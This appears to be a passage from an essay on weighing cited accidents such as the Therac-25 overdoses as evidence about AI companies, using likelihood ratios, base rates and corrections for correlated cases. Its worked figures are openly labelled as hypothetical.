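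Multiplying the ratios in this way is valid only if the details are independent under each explanation, and these probably are not. A company that wrongly believed that modifying the microswitch had fixed the machine might consider the Hamilton overdose resolved and see no need for another check. Given the first detail, the other two are therefore more likely under good faith, with probabilities of perhaps 0.3 and 0.5. The ratios become 2, 2 and 1.6, their product is 6.4, and the probability that AECL dismissed reports falls to 86 per cent.

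Fairfield and Charman acknowledge that nobody can specify such probabilities unambiguously. They think the exercise is still worthwhile because it shows where people disagree. For instance, two readers of the AECL file might find that they disagree only about how likely an honest company was to send the Yakima letter.

The political scientists Macartan Humphreys and Alan Jacobs go further and combine such clues with data from many cases. Suppose software causes 20 per cent of radiotherapy overdoses. The display wrongly shows an underdose in 60 per cent of the overdoses that software causes and in 10 per cent of the others. When investigators find an overdose with such a display, the probability that software caused it is

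(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 60 per cent.

After using the base rate to help explain the case, researchers can use the case to help correct that rate, counting it as roughly 0.6 of a software accident when they recalculate the share.

### Accidents that share a cause

It is also easy to mistake related whole accidents for independent evidence. For example, someone might count the Therac-25's six overdoses as six separate pieces of evidence. If they were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 2 for some claim, their combined ratio would be 64, which would raise the claim's probability from 10 per cent to 88 per cent.

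But all six involved one design and one manufacturer. Survey statisticians have a formula for the number of independent observations that n related ones are worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.5, the six overdoses are worth 1.7 independent ones, and the probability rises only to about 27 per cent. However many such accidents someone adds, they can never be worth more than two.

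How correlated the accidents are as evidence depends on the claim they are used to support. The six Therac-25 overdoses all involved one manufacturer, AECL, so they should count as one case for the claim that manufacturers mishandle complaints. The two 737 MAX crashes likewise count as one case of Boeing's design process. The second overdose at Tyler also added little to what the first had shown about software. But repeated overdoses are informative for a claim about AECL itself. Its machines were still overdosing patients nine months after the Hamilton accident, which is part of the evidence that AECL had not investigated properly.

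### Weighing a cited accident

Someone who meets an old accident in an argument about AI can weigh it as follows:

1. State the claim precisely, including whether it concerns the machine, its operators or the company.
2. Find out how the accident came to be cited, and look for similar cases that ended well.
3. Check the facts, and compare how well they fit at least one rival explanation.
4. Look for a base rate with a known exposure, counting accidents that share a cause only once.
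5. Compare the old and new systems where they are most likely to differ, and choose how much the old cases should count before calculating anything.
6. Calculate the result for a range of choices, with and without the cited accident.
7. Treat a case that points the other way in the same manner.

Suppose someone cites the Therac-25 to argue that companies selling AI agents will often fail to investigate credible reports of serious harm. The claim is about companies, so it does not matter that AI agents lack the hardware of a radiation therapy machine. The case is filtered evidence, because people cite it for the patient deaths, and a manufacturer that found a similar fault after the first complaint would not be famous. The facts are well documented, and they fit a company that dismissed reports better than one that acted in good faith, though by less than simply multiplying the weight of each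 fact would suggest.

Nobody seems to have published the relevant base rate. Calculating it would require a list of manufacturers that had received credible reports, compiled without regard to how they responded. Suppose such a list contained 40 makers of software-controlled medical devices, including AECL, and 12 of them had failed to investigate properly. Suppose also that AI companies had received five such reports and failed to investigate two.

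The two industries should be compared at the point where staff receive a report and decide whether to look for the cause. Commercial pressure is present in both. But an AI company can rerun its model thousands of times, which AECL could not do with a patient's treatment, and AECL had to answer to medical regulators with no close equivalent in AI. A reasonable person might count each device maker as a quarter of an AI company. The estimated share of reports that AI companies fail to investigate is then

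(2 + 0.25 × 12 + 0.5) / (5 + 0.25 × 40 + 1) = 5.5/16 ≈ 34 per cent.

The estimate would be 42 per cent if the device makers did not count at all and 32 per cent if they counted in full. The choice matters little here because the old and new rates are similar. Removing AECL, the company behind the best-known software accident, would lower the estimate by about one percentage point, to 33 per cent. Adding a manufacturer that recalled its product after the first complaint would lower it by about half a point.

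The Therac-25 case is more useful for deciding what to look for in the five AI reports. Investigators could ask whether the company reproduced the failure before announcing a fix, whether it told customers about one another's complaints, and whether it acted when outsiders asked for an independent check.
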